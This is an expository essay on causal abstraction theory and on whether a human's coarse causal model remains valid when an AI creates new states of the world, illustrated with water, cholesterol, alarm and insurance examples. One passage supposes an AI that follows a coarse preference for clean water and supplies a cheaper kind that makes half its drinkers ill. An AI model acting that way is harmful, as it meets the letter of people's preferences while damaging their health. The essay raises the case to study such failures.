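# Uniform and distribution-relative causal abstraction when an AI creates unprecedented states of the world

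## What does it mean for a human's causal model to be an abstraction of an AI's?

A causal model of a system lets us work out what happens when the system runs undisturbed and what would happen if someone intervened on it. Most systems have more than one such model. For example, a physicist can describe a gas by the motions of its molecules or by its temperature and pressure. The theory of causal abstraction is about when the coarser model is a faithful summary of the finer one, meaning that both models give matching predictions about the effects of interventions.

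In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that what people value is a function of variables in their own models of the world, such as trees, cars and the happiness of other people. An AI may predict the world well using quite different variables. For it to act on human preferences, we need to know which functions of its variables, if any, correspond to the human ones. Wentworth leaves open what "correspond" should mean, and he doubts that every human variable has a counterpart (his example is the happiness of ghosts). He also notes that an AI's actions may not fit the human model at all, as genetic engineering might not have fitted a premodern thinker's model. Causal abstraction is one precise candidate for this correspondence. It uses a function that maps states of the AI's detailed model to states of the human's coarse model, so that preferences over the coarse states could in principle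 be translated into preferences over the detailed ones.

### Structural causal models

The models here are *structural causal models*. Such a model consists of variables and, for each variable it explains, an equation that gives the variable's value from the values of its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas level is the product of whether the gas is connected (0 or 1) and the knob's position (0 to 3). The flame is the gas level times the igniter, which is 1 if someone presses it and 0 if not. How well the meat cooks is the flame times a variable for whether there is meat on the grill.

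Gas level, flame and cooking are *endogenous* variables, because the model's equations determine their values. The connection, the knob, the igniter and the presence of meat are *exogenous* variables, because their values come from outside the model. A *context* is a setting of all the exogenous variables. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and meat on the grill, the equations give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat. If no variable depends on itself, directly or through other variables, every context determines the value of every variable.

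An *intervention* sets an endogenous variable to a chosen value, replacing that variable's own equation and leaving the others unchanged. For example, somebody who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match can get a low flame regardless of the gas level. In the model, we replace the equation for the flame with "flame = 1". The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3, because an intervention can change a variable's effects but not its causes. Correlations alone would lead us to treat the low flame as evidence of a low gas level.

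A *distribution over contexts* gives each context a probability. Because a context determines the values of all the endogenous variables, the distribution also gives a probability to each complete state of those variables. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, define the probability of a state as the total probability of the contexts that lead to it. An intervention changes the equations, so it can change which contexts lead to which state, but the probabilities are added up in the same way. A model with a distribution over contexts therefore gives a distribution over states for each intervention.

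Usually only some interventions matter. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, therefore made a list of *allowed interventions* part of the model. In their example, a room has two light bulbs and a window without curtains. Nobody can reach the light switch, but anyone can unscrew a bulb. The list then has four entries: remove the first bulb, remove the second, remove both, or do nothing. For Beckers and Halpern, the list contains the interventions "that we care about for some reason or other", for instance because they are within our control.

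Some theorems make it reasonable to suppose that capable AI systems have causal models. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that keeps choosing optimally under a large set of changes to its environment. For almost all decision problems in the class studied, the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its success. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate. The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not influence the environment, and this assumption fails for an AI whose decisions bring about new states of the world.

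A later result has no such restriction. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) showed that if an agent reliably reaches goals of several steps, its behaviour must encode the approximate probabilities with which its actions lead from one state to another. One can rewrite these probabilities as a structural causal model by moving the randomness into exogenous variables. The guarantee is weak for improbable transitions, where the relative error can be very large, so a competent but imperfect agent need not have learned them. The theorems therefore support talk of an AI's causal model, but they don't guarantee that the model is accurate about unlikely events.

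### The state map, the intervention map and exact transformation

The AI's detailed model is the *low-level model*, and the human's coarse one is the *high-level model*. Two functions relate them, which *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) calls the *state map* and the *intervention map*. The state map, τ, sends each detailed state to the coarse state it counts as. The intervention map, ω, sends each allowed detailed intervention to a coarse one.

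Rubenstein and colleagues give a medical example of a badly chosen coarse variable. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, and according to the consensus that Rubenstein and colleagues cite, LDL is bad for the heart and HDL is good for it. The state map here adds the two levels and leaves the heart disease variable as it is. The intervention map turns "bring LDL to 130 and HDL to 50" into "bring total cholesterol to 180" (illustrative figures).

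Now take any allowed detailed intervention. There are two routes from it to a distribution over coarse states. One can carry out the intervention in the detailed model and then coarsen the outcome with the state map. Or one can coarsen first, by translating the intervention with ω, and then carry out the translated intervention in the coarse model. The two models agree if both routes end at the same distribution, whichever allowed intervention one started from:

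**τ(Pr_L[i]) = Pr_H[ω(i)]  for every allowed low-level intervention i**

Pr_L[i] is the distribution over detailed states when i is in force, and Pr_H[ω(i)] is the distribution over coarse states under its translation. Applying τ to a distribution gives each coarse state the total probability of all the detailed states that τ maps to it. *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, Wentworth's review of Beckers and Halpern's paper, informally states the requirement that the two models should make the same predictions in the cases where both make one.

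Total cholesterol fails this test. "LDL to 130, HDL to 50" and "LDL to 100, HDL to 80" both translate to "total to 180", but the first is worse for the heart. The coarse model has only one distribution over heart disease for "total to 180", and it would need two to match both interventions. This is presumably why some of the dietary experiments found that raising cholesterol increased heart disease and others found the reverse. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) gives the general rule that if two detailed interventions translate to the same coarse intervention but have different effects, no coarse model can be consistent with both.

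Rubenstein and colleagues call the high-level model an *exact transformation* of the low-level one if, under one fixed pair of distributions over contexts, some intervention map satisfies the equation above and two further conditions. First, every intervention on the high-level list must be the translation of at least one low-level intervention. Otherwise, the high-level model would describe manipulations that nobody could carry out. Second, the map must preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention does everything another does and perhaps more, the same must hold of their translations.

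Matching distributions are not enough without the second condition. Suppose the coarse variable is the sum of two quantities that always cancel out when left alone, so that without intervention the sum is always zero. An intervention map that did not preserve order could translate "do nothing" in the detailed model as "force the sum to zero" in the coarse one, and the distributions would still match.

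When a transformation is exact, one may reason about the effects of interventions in the coarse model alone and forget the detail. The example that comes closest to everyday practice is averaging. Take n causes W₁ to Wₙ and m effects Z₁ to Zₘ, where each effect is a weighted sum of the causes plus a background term. The coarse model has only two variables, the average cause Ŵ and the average effect Ẑ. In general this will not work, since one cause may matter more than another and the average conceals which of them has gone up. But suppose that each cause has the same total weight a when one adds its weights over all the effects. Then it makes no difference to the average effect which cause carries a given amount, and the coarse equation is

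**Ẑ = (an/m) Ŵ + the average of the background terms**

Rubenstein and colleagues print the coefficient as a/m, but Beckers and Halpern give the correct an/m for the same example. Suppose there are two causes and two effects, with Z₁ = W₁ + 2W₂ and Z₂ = 2W₁ + W₂, ignoring background terms. Each cause's weights sum to 3, so the coefficient is 3 × 2/2 = 3. Setting the causes to 0 and 4 produces effects of 8 and 4, while setting them to 2 and 2 produces 6 and 6. In both cases the average cause is 2 and the average effect is 6, as the coarse equation predicts.

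The allowed interventions in this example set all the causes together, all the effects together, both, or nothing. They exclude setting W₁ alone because that would leave the other causes free to vary, so no single forced value of the average could represent it. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their examples would stop being exact if one enlarged the set of interventions. The distribution over contexts, however, can be anything, because the equal weights keep the coarse model correct however the background terms behave. This makes the coarse model what Beckers and Halpern call a *uniform* transformation. The definition of exact transformation requires agreement only under the one pair of distributions at hand.

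Exact transformation is the most permissive notion in Beckers and Halpern's series, and they think it too permissive to capture what people mean by abstraction. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, report that the field has no consensus about which of several closely related notions suits which situation. Exactness relates a model to another model, not to the world, so a coarse model that agrees perfectly with a wrong detailed model is also wrong. The essay *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* accepts that the grounding must therefore stop somewhere, at a model one already has reason to trust.

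### Clean water and dirty water

A small example is enough to show what the definition leaves open. Water comes in three kinds. Kind 1 leaves people well, and kinds 2 and 3 make them ill. The AI's model, which is correct, has one exogenous variable U, the kind that the source happens to deliver. It has two endogenous variables, the kind K that people drink and their health H, with these equations:

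- K = U
- H = well if K = 1; H = ill if K = 2 or K = 3

The human judges water by eye, and kind 2 looks exactly like kind 1. So the human's model has only "clean" and "dirty". Its exogenous variable V takes one of these two values, and its endogenous variables are the quality Q of the water and, again, health:

- Q = V
- H = well if Q = clean; H = ill if Q = dirty

In this model, only dirty water causes illness. The state map replaces kinds 1 and 2 with "clean" and kind 3 with "dirty", and leaves health unchanged. It sends (1, well) to (clean, well) and (3, ill) to (dirty, ill). It also sends (2, ill) to (clean, ill), a combination the human's equations never produce.

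Kind 2 has never occurred, because no natural source yields it and nobody has known how to make it. Suppose the source has so far delivered kind 1 with probability 0.9 and kind 3 with probability 0.1, so kind 2 has probability 0. The matching distribution for the human's model is 0.9 for clean and 0.1 for dirty. The allowed interventions are those people have been able to carry out: doing nothing, "supply kind 1" and "supply kind 3". The intervention map translates these to doing nothing, "supply clean water" and "supply dirty water". We can now follow both routes for each intervention.

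| Allowed intervention | Intervene in the AI's model, then coarsen | Coarsen, then intervene in the human's model |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, well) has probability 0.9 and (3, ill) has 0.1; coarsened, (clean, well) 0.9 and (dirty, ill) 0.1 | (clean, well) 0.9 and (dirty, ill) 0.1 |
| Supply kind 1 | (1, well) is certain; coarsened, (clean, well) | Supply clean water: (clean, well) is certain |
| Supply kind 3 | (3, ill) is certain; coarsened, (dirty, ill) | Supply dirty water: (dirty, ill) is certain |

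The last two columns agree in every row. The intervention map also meets its two conditions. Each of the three coarse interventions corresponds to at least one detailed intervention, and the map preserves the order of interventions, because doing nothing maps to doing nothing and neither "supply kind 1" nor "supply kind 3" includes the other. The human's model is therefore an exact transformation of the AI's under the past distribution, as Rubenstein and colleagues define the term.

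The check would have passed with any other split of probability between kinds 1 and 3, provided that kind 2 kept its probability of zero and the human's distribution matched. The result also didn't depend on what the AI's second equation implies about kind 2, so every entry in the table would be the same if kind 2 were harmless or cured every known disease. Beckers and Halpern note the general reason, which is that the definition puts very few constraints on the high-level model when few contexts have positive probability or few interventions are on the list.

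Then an AI builds a plant that produces kind 2, and the state map counts its water as clean. The human was right about every glass of water anyone had drunk before that day. Does that justify still using the human's model, and the preference for clean water that goes with it, once the plant exists?

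## What must hold for an abstraction to survive every distribution?

The human's model of the water passed the test for exactness only because the past distribution gave kind 2 no probability. Beckers and Halpern want an abstraction to hold without that sort of help, so they require agreement under every distribution over the low-level contexts. The state map τ and the intervention map ω stay fixed. The high-level model is a *uniform transformation* of the low-level one if

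**for every Pr_L there is a Pr_H such that, for every allowed intervention i, τ(Pr_L[i]) = Pr_H[ω(i)]**

The name has nothing to do with the flat distribution that statisticians call uniform.

The quantifier over Pr_H comes after the one over Pr_L, so we may choose new probabilities for the human's model whenever those of the AI's model change. But it comes before the one over i, so the same choice must work for all the allowed interventions. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2025) proposes a requirement between exactness and uniformity, and describes uniformity as consistency across all joint environments. Taken literally, that would pair every low-level distribution with every high-level one, and hardly any coarse model would pass. Even in the averaging example, a given distribution over the detailed causes fits only one distribution over their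 average. The review *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022) gives the weaker reading, in which only the low-level distribution varies freely.

### From every distribution to every context

Even two contexts have infinitely many distributions over them, so nobody could check them one at a time. Theorem 3.8 in Beckers and Halpern's paper makes this unnecessary. A *context map*, τ_U, sends each low-level context to a high-level one. It is *compatible* with the state map if, for every low-level context u and every allowed intervention i,

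**τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))**

M_L(u, i) is the one state that the low-level model reaches in context u under intervention i, and M_H is defined the same way for the high-level model. The equation contains no probabilities. According to the theorem, the high-level model is a uniform transformation exactly when a compatible context map exists.

Suppose first that the transformation is uniform. We can then build the map one context at a time:

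1. Pick a low-level context u and let Pr_L put probability 1 on it.
2. Under each allowed intervention i, the low-level model now reaches M_L(u, i) with certainty. Coarsened, this is the state τ(M_L(u, i)), also with certainty.
3. By uniformity, some Pr_H matches this for every i. So, for each i, the high-level contexts that lead to the right coarse state under ω(i) have a total probability of 1.
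4. This gives one set of high-level contexts for each intervention, and each set leaves out only probability zero. If there are finitely or countably many interventions, all the sets together still leave out only probability zero, so at least one high-level context belongs to every set. Make it the partner of u.
5. Do the same for every other low-level context.

For the other direction, suppose we have a compatible context map and an arbitrary Pr_L. We give each high-level context the total probability of the low-level contexts that the map sends to it. The probability of a coarse state under ω(i) is then the total probability of the u for which M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) is that state. By the compatibility equation, these are the same u for which τ(M_L(u, i)) is that state. The left side of the uniformity condition assigns their total probability to that state, so the two sides agree.

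So an abstraction holds for all distributions exactly when it holds for each single context. If every context has a partner, every mixture of contexts has a matching mixture of partners. When both models are known and there are finitely many contexts and interventions, we can check this in finitely many steps.

Step 4 needs the list of interventions to be countable. Beckers and Halpern state this condition in the proposition that supplies the context map but omit it from the theorem, which can fail without it. Suppose the allowed interventions set a dial to any real number from 0 to 1. In the detailed model, a bell never rings. In the coarse model, the bell rings only if the dial exactly equals a background number N. If N is spread evenly over the interval, the coarse bell stays silent with probability 1 at each setting, so the transformation is uniform. But every value of N makes the bell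 ring at one setting, so no detailed context has a coarse context that matches it under every intervention. The converse, that a context map implies uniformity, holds without countability. The averaging example has uncountably many interventions, and its context map averages the background terms.

Beckers and Halpern's voting example gives a less trivial map. Ninety-nine people vote on a proposition after a campaign that may run one, both or neither of two advertisements. A low-level context determines which advertisements run and how each person would vote under each of the four combinations. The coarse model contains the advertisements, the vote totals for three groups of 33 people, and the winner. Adding up each group's votes under each combination gives the corresponding coarse context. This works for every low-level context, provided that the only interventions allowed are on the advertisements.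 Forcing one person's vote would have no clear counterpart among the group totals.

One can also chain context maps, so composing two uniform transformations gives another uniform transformation (Theorem 3.9). *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) defines abstractions using category theory, and these compose in the same way.

### The water again

The AI's water model has three contexts, one for each kind of water the source might deliver. For each context, the table gives the coarsened outcome under each allowed intervention and the human context, if any, that reproduces the whole row.

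| Source delivers | Do nothing | Supply kind 1 | Supply kind 3 | Partner in the human's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind 1 | (clean, well) | (clean, well) | (dirty, ill) | V = clean |
| Kind 2 | (clean, ill) | (clean, well) | (dirty, ill) | none |
| Kind 3 | (dirty, ill) | (clean, well) | (dirty, ill) | V = dirty |

If kind 2 has probability 1 and there are no interventions, the coarsened outcome is (clean, ill). Without interventions, the human's model produces only (clean, well) and (dirty, ill), whatever the distribution over V. Even a small probability of kind 2 is enough for the failure, because the human's model gives (clean, ill) probability zero. The human's model is therefore not a uniform transformation of the AI's. It would be uniform if the state map counted kind 2 as dirty, because the context "kind 2" would then correspond to V = dirty.

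Distributions can also hide a difference even when every context has positive probability. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, describe an alarm that rings if there is an earthquake or smoke, except that a fault reverses its behaviour half of the time. Their coarse model merges earthquake and smoke into "disaster". A coarse model in which disasters have no effect on the alarm would still pass as an exact transformation, even though the allowed interventions include forcing a disaster and preventing one, because the alarm rings half of the time either way. But if the contexts without the fault have probability 1, the alarm rings exactly when there is a disaster. In each context of this coarse model, the alarm either rings in both cases or in neither, so no coarse context matches a fault-free one, and the uniform requirement correctly rejects the model.

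### Two unrelated models that still pass

Beckers and Halpern motivate uniformity with an extreme case, their Example 3.4, in which the two models are unrelated. The same construction works for the AI's water model and the gas grill model. The only allowed intervention is doing nothing, and the state map sends every state of the water model to the one grill state in which the gas level is 3, the flame is 3 and the meat is well done. If one kind of water has probability 1, and the grill context that produces this state also has probability 1, then the grill model is an exact transformation of the water model. A constant map in the other direction makes the water model an exact transformation of the grill model.

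This is a good reason to distrust exactness. Beckers and Halpern add that neither model is a uniform transformation of the other, but their definitions imply that the grill model is a uniform transformation of the water model. Whatever distribution the water has, the state map sends every outcome to the same grill state, so that state has probability 1 after coarsening. Assigning probability 1 to the grill context above gives the same result, so every Pr_L has a suitable Pr_H. In terms of the theorem, the context map sends all three kinds of water to that one grill context, and the compatibility equation holds for the only intervention on the list. The remark about the example looks like a slip, and it doesn't affect the theorem.

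The construction does violate Beckers and Halpern's later requirement that the state map be *surjective*, meaning that every coarse state is the image of at least one detailed state. The grill has 64 states (four gas levels × four flames × four degrees of cooking), and the constant map reaches only one of them. Varying the low-level distribution cannot expose errors in parts of the coarse model that the state map never reaches.

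### Few interventions and changing probabilities

The grill example also depended on the short list of interventions. If the only intervention on the list is doing nothing, the compatibility equation only requires that every coarse state the AI's model gives rise to also occurs in some context of the human's model. A human model with enough background noise meets this condition whatever its causal arrows are. For example, suppose the human allows for an unexplained factor that reverses the usual effect of water on health when it is present. The context "kind 2" now corresponds to clean water with the factor present, which leaves people ill. The other two contexts correspond to the same human contexts as before, with the factor absent. The human's model is now a uniform transformation, even though the human has learned nothing about kind 2.

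The repair fails if "supply kind 1" is put back on the list of interventions. In the context "kind 2", this intervention replaces bad water with good in the AI's model, and people are well. In the human's model the water was already clean, so forcing it to be clean has no effect, and people stay ill. More noise would not help, because of a general rule for structural causal models that Xia and Bareinboim cite, called composition: forcing a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Any human model with these two variables must therefore give the same health with and without the intervention, while in the AI's model health differs. How demanding uniformity is depends heavily on which interventions are on the list.

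Uniformity also preserves the human's equations but not the human's probabilities. In the original human model, the transformation is uniform if the state map counts kind 2 as dirty. In the past, 90% of the water was clean. If an AI's plant changes the supply to 10% kind 1, 80% kind 2 and 10% kind 3, the matching human distribution has 90% dirty water. In the human's model, dirty water still makes people ill, but anyone who still expects 90% of the water to be clean will be badly wrong. They can use the context map to get the new figure, but only if they know the new low-level distribution.

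The change may involve more than a single percentage. In another of Xia and Bareinboim's coarse alarm models, two independent coins decide whether the alarm rings, one if there is a disaster and the other if there is none. This model gives the right probabilities for every allowed intervention, but it can get counterfactuals wrong. If there was a disaster and the alarm rang, the detailed model implies that the alarm would certainly not have rung without the disaster, while the two coins give a probability of one half. The model is still a uniform transformation, because every low-level context corresponds to a setting of the coins in which they show opposite faces. Uniformity lets us replace the independent coins with coins that always show opposite faces, which gives the right answer. The equations stay the same, but the human has to give up the assumption that the background coins are independent.

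### τ-abstraction

Two further examples persuaded Beckers and Halpern that uniformity was still too weak. The first (Example 3.10) concerns the intervention map and uses two models of a switch and a lamp. In the wired model the lamp follows the switch, and in the unwired model each has its own background variable. The allowed interventions set the switch on or off in the wired model, and set both switch and lamp on or both off in the unwired model. The state map is the identity, and the intervention map pairs the two "on" interventions with each other and the two "off" interventions with each other. Paired interventions therefore produce the same state, with switch and lamp both on or both off, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other even though they plainly describe different devices.

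Neither list includes doing nothing, which matters here. If we add it, the unwired model can reach "switch off, lamp on" without intervention. The wired model cannot match this, so it is no longer a uniform transformation of the unwired model. The unwired model is still a uniform transformation of the wired one.

In Example 3.11, the high-level model adds to an arbitrary low-level model a variable that affects all the others. For example, suppose the human's model adds Wentworth's ghosts to the AI's model. The original equations hold as long as the ghosts are at peace, but anything may happen if they are angry. The state map keeps each detailed state unchanged and adds "ghosts at peace". For any low-level distribution, we can choose a high-level one that gives angry ghosts probability zero. The human's model is therefore a uniform transformation of the AI's, whatever it implies about angry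 ghosts.

Beckers and Halpern's repair is to let the state map determine the intervention map. Any intervention leaves certain states open. "LDL to 130", for instance, leaves open every state in which LDL is 130. Apply the state map to all of these. If the result is exactly the set of states that some coarse intervention leaves open, that coarse intervention is the translation. If there is no such coarse intervention, the detailed one has no translation and must come off the list. "LDL to 130" with HDL free gives totals of 130 and upwards, and no intervention on total cholesterol leaves precisely those open, so it has to go. The high-level model is a *τ-abstraction* of the low-level one if

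- the state map is surjective;
- there is a compatible context map that is surjective too, so that every high-level context is the partner of some low-level context;
- the high-level interventions are exactly the translations, under this rule, of the low-level ones.

With an identity state map, "switch on" can only translate to "switch on", which distinguishes the wired model from the unwired one. The model with ghosts fails because no detailed state maps to one with angry ghosts. The second condition excludes the model with two independent coins, since no low-level context corresponds to coins that show the same face. Every τ-abstraction is a uniform transformation, so it holds under all distributions, and its definition does not mention probability. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) starts from τ-abstraction to develop a theory of approximate abstractions.

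Xia and Bareinboim think that a surjective state map brings no mathematical benefit and only expresses the idea that an abstraction should be simpler than what it abstracts from, whereas Lorenz and Tull build a form of surjectivity into their general definition. Surjectivity does seem to have a mathematical benefit. Under the translation rule, "do nothing" translates to "do nothing" only if the state map reaches every coarse state. In the ghost example, it would translate to "force the ghosts to be at peace".

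Even τ-abstraction can accept a bad state map when few interventions are allowed. In one of Xia and Bareinboim's deliberately absurd state maps for the alarm, "disaster" stands for "no earthquake, or the alarm is ringing" and "alarm" stands for smoke. They use it to argue against exactness, but it also meets all three conditions above if doing nothing is the only allowed intervention and the coarse model leaves disaster and alarm unconnected. A *strong* τ-abstraction rules this out by allowing every detailed intervention that has a translation and requiring the translations to include every possible coarse intervention. This requirement is so demanding that even a description of a falling object by its kinetic and potential energy fails it.

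### A reply from causal spaces

Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf (2024), in *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces*, trace the problem to structural causal models themselves. In such a model, one distribution over the exogenous variables determines both what we observe when the system runs undisturbed and what happens when we intervene, so a convenient choice of that distribution can hide a difference in both. A *causal space* has no exogenous variables or structural equations. It consists of a distribution for the undisturbed system and, separately, a distribution over outcomes for every way of setting any of the variables. They require a transformation to preserve the undisturbed distribution and the effects of all interventions on the coarse variables, not just a selected subset, starting from every detailed state, however improbable.

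This works well for the water. Setting the kind to 1 and setting it to 2 both count as setting the water to clean, but they have different effects, so the transformation fails even if kind 2 has never occurred. But this is largely because the full list of interventions is used. Ordinary exactness would also have failed under the past distribution if the list had included "supply kind 2".

A choice of probabilities can mask differences in Buchholz and colleagues' framework, although they conclude that it cannot. If every state of the grill maps to the single water state (1, well), and the water is kind 1 with certainty, both of their conditions hold but the effects of kinds 2 and 3 are unconstrained. They later acknowledge more generally that matching interventions does not restrict the coarse model at states outside the support of its distribution. They prove that at most one coarse causal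 structure fits if the state map is deterministic and surjective and every coarse variable has detailed counterparts, so surjectivity again excludes the unrelated model.

The faulty alarm raises a harder problem for the reply. In a causal space, the distribution for "force a disaster" already includes the fault that reverses the alarm half the time, so the alarm rings with probability one half whether or not there is a disaster. A coarse model in which disasters have no effect on the alarm therefore passes the test, even though its state map is surjective and every intervention is allowed. If somebody mends the fault, the coarse model becomes wrong. Buchholz and colleagues could answer that a mended alarm is a different causal space, since they treat these distributions as basic and see no sense in a transformation defined independently of probabilities. But then the guarantee holds only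 while the background stays the same, and anyone who expects it to change would have to include the fault as a variable in the model.

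## How does an abstraction that fits past experience fail when an AI changes the world?

An AI that acts on the world also changes the background against which people learned their causal model. When it opens the plant in the water example, it intervenes on the water people drink, replacing whatever the source would have delivered with kind 2. In a model of the following year's water supply, the plant is already running, so it is part of the source, and the decision to open it lies outside the model. Opening the plant is therefore an intervention in a model that covers the moment of action, and a change in the distribution over contexts in a model of the period that follows.

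So leaving "supply kind 2" off the list of allowed interventions doesn't exclude kind 2 from consideration, because it comes back as a context. A single model could span both years and treat the AI's decision as an endogenous variable. The distribution over contexts might then stay the same, but the list of allowed interventions would have to include every decision the AI could take.

Some interventions have lasting effects that a new distribution over U can't represent. Suppose the AI gives everyone a lasting remedy that keeps them well whatever they drink. In every context of the AI's original model, kind 3 makes people ill, so no distribution over U can describe what happens the following year. A model of that year needs a new exogenous variable for the remedy or a new equation for health.

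### Four kinds of novelty

An AI can create four kinds of novelty. In the table, a definition covers a kind of novelty if any human model that met the definition before the change is sure to remain correct after it, once people have adjusted the model's probabilities.

| What is new | In the water example | Exact under the past distribution | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| A context that had zero or tiny probability | The source begins to deliver kind 2 | Not covered | Covered |
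| A changed mix of detailed states inside one human category | Kind 2 rises from 1% to 90% of clean water | Not covered | Covered, but the human's probabilities may change a great deal |
| An intervention outside the allowed set | Somebody supplies kind 2 on purpose | Not covered | Not covered |
| A variable or value missing even from the AI's model | The plant produces a fourth kind of water | Not covered | Not covered |

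### Contexts with little or no past probability

The past distribution doesn't determine what would happen in a state that has always had probability zero. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, give an example with two quantities that have always varied together in a bell-shaped distribution. An action then sets the first to exactly 0, and the second is exactly 5. The action may have set only the first quantity directly, even though the second usually lies near 0 when the first does. The first had probability zero of being exactly 0, so a model in which the second is always 5 at that single point fits the past distribution just as well.

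Much the same problem arises if kind 2 was very rare rather than absent. If it had turned up in one glass in ten million, the human's model would strictly fail the test for exactness, but nobody would have noticed, and a test that tolerates small errors in probability would have passed the model. The error becomes large only when the plant opens. Uniformity avoids this because it requires every context to have a partner in the human's model, however improbable the context is.

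### A changed mix inside one category

An AI can also upset the human's model without producing a single unfamiliar state. Human categories usually lump together many detailed states. Calories, for example, which Xia and Bareinboim use as an illustration, combine carbohydrates, fat and protein into one number. This is harmless as long as the states in a category have the same coarse effects, and the *abstract invariance condition* requires exactly that. Take any two detailed states v₁ and v₂ that the state map sends to the same coarse state. For every context u and every coarse variable C, the condition demands

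**τ_C(f_C(v₁, u)) = τ_C(f_C(v₂, u))**

Here f_C(v, u) stands for the values that the AI's equations give to the detailed variables behind C when their causes are as in v, and τ_C coarsens those values. The original water example violates the condition because kinds 1 and 2 both count as clean, but the equation for health gives "well" for one and "ill" for the other.

The condition requires more than equal rates of illness. Suppose kind 1 harmed only the one person in a hundred who has a certain allergy, and kind 2 harmed only the one in a hundred who has a different allergy. The mix of the two kinds would not change how many people fall ill, but the condition would still fail because in some contexts the two kinds affect the same person differently. This strictness is useful because an AI might change how common each allergy is.

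Total cholesterol violates the condition because LDL and HDL have opposite effects on heart disease. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with stylised numbers. LDL and HDL vary independently and equally widely, and a score for heart disease equals 2 × LDL − HDL, plus noise. In observational data, the score rises by ½ on average for each extra unit of total cholesterol. But if an action raises the total by one unit through LDL alone, the score rises by 2, and if it does so through HDL alone, the score falls by 1. The ½ figure is right only when LDL and HDL contribute equally to the rise, as they do on average in the observed population.

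The slope could even change sign in a different population. With the same equation, if the variance of HDL were four times that of LDL, the observed slope would be (2 × 1 − 4)/(1 + 4) = −0.4, so high total cholesterol would look protective. An AI could cause this reversal by introducing a diet that only made HDL more variable, even though the effects of LDL and HDL on the heart did not change.

An insurance example in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* shows the same thing with categories instead of sums. There are two cheap insurance plans and one expensive one. An insurer accepts a claim with probability 0.9 under the good cheap plan, 0.1 under the bad cheap plan and 0.9 under the expensive plan. Half of each company's customers have the expensive plan. At the first company, 40% have the good cheap plan and 10% the bad one, and at the second company these figures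 are the other way round. The probability that a "cheap plan" leads to acceptance is therefore

- at the first company, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- at the second company, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

If the two companies have equally many customers, the pooled figure is 0.50. If the first has 70% of them, it is 0.596. An AI broker that moved everyone to the second company would lower it to 0.26 without making any plan better or worse. The problem is common in practice. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) finds that comparing values of an aggregated treatment can mix incongruent comparisons between its components, even under ideal conditions for causal inference, and notes that empirical researchers use such variables widely.

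The water example shows how large the error can be. Let kind 2 now be something that has always been present in small amounts, and let illness be a matter of chance. Kind 1 makes 1% of its drinkers ill, and kind 2 makes 50% ill. If kind 2 makes up a share q of all clean water, the proportion of clean-water drinkers who fall ill is

**(1 − q) × 1% + q × 50% = 1% + q × 49%**

When kind 2 makes up 1% of clean water, 1.49% of drinkers fall ill. If an AI's plant raises that share to 90%, the illness rate rises to 45.1%, about thirty times as high, even though every glass is still of a kind that people drank before.

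An AI that follows only the human preference for clean over dirty water could easily cause such a shift. The preference ranks both kinds of clean water equally, so any other consideration decides between them. If kind 2 is slightly cheaper to make, the AI has a reason to supply only kind 2, and if it does, half of the people who drink it will fall ill.

Whether uniformity rules this out depends on which interventions are allowed. Suppose each context determines which kind the source delivers and whether a given person would fall ill from each kind. If doing nothing is the only allowed intervention, a background variable for bad luck with clean water, like the unexplained factor in the original water example, is enough to make the human's model uniform. When the mix changes, the human's equation still holds, but the probability of bad luck, which had been low enough to make clean water worth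 having, rises from 1.49% to 45.1%.

If the list includes both "supply kind 1" and "supply kind 2", the human's model is no longer uniform, because both translate to "supply clean water" and some people would tolerate kind 1 but not kind 2.

### Averaging over the lost detail

The abstract invariance condition is hard to check without the true detailed model, and any compression that discards relevant detail violates it. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* therefore proposes *projected abstractions*, which give a coarse intervention a definite effect even when the condition fails. For the insurance example, the construction works as follows:

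1. Split the plan into the part that the coarse model keeps (cheap or expensive) and the part that it loses (which of the cheap plans).
2. Make the lost part an exogenous variable of the coarse model.
3. Give each cheap plan its past probability among cheap plans, given the causes of the choice, which here means the company.
4. Let acceptance depend on both parts.

"Choose a cheap plan" at the first company now means randomly drawing the good plan with probability 0.8 and the bad one with probability 0.2. The resulting coarse model provably gives the same answers as the detailed one to every question about the coarse variables, including counterfactual ones. But it needs an extra arrow from company to acceptance, because the company provides information about which cheap plan a customer has, even though it doesn't directly influence acceptance.

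The weights in step 3 come from the distribution over contexts, so the average is specific to that distribution. A projected model built when kind 2 made up 1% of clean water gives an illness rate of 1.49%, and will keep giving that rate after the plant opens unless somebody rebuilds the model. The paper also considers defining the coarse effect by its smallest or largest possible value, but rejects these as too extreme to match what a practitioner would normally mean. Past proportions are a poor guide when an AI chooses the plan for its own reasons, though they are a sensible choice for someone who picks a cheap plan without looking further.

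Projection can handle a change in the mix only when the change works through a variable that the coarse model has kept. If customers move from one company to the other, 0.74 and 0.26 remain correct, and only their weights in the pooled figure change. But if the first company starts selling mostly the bad plan, 0.74 is no longer correct.

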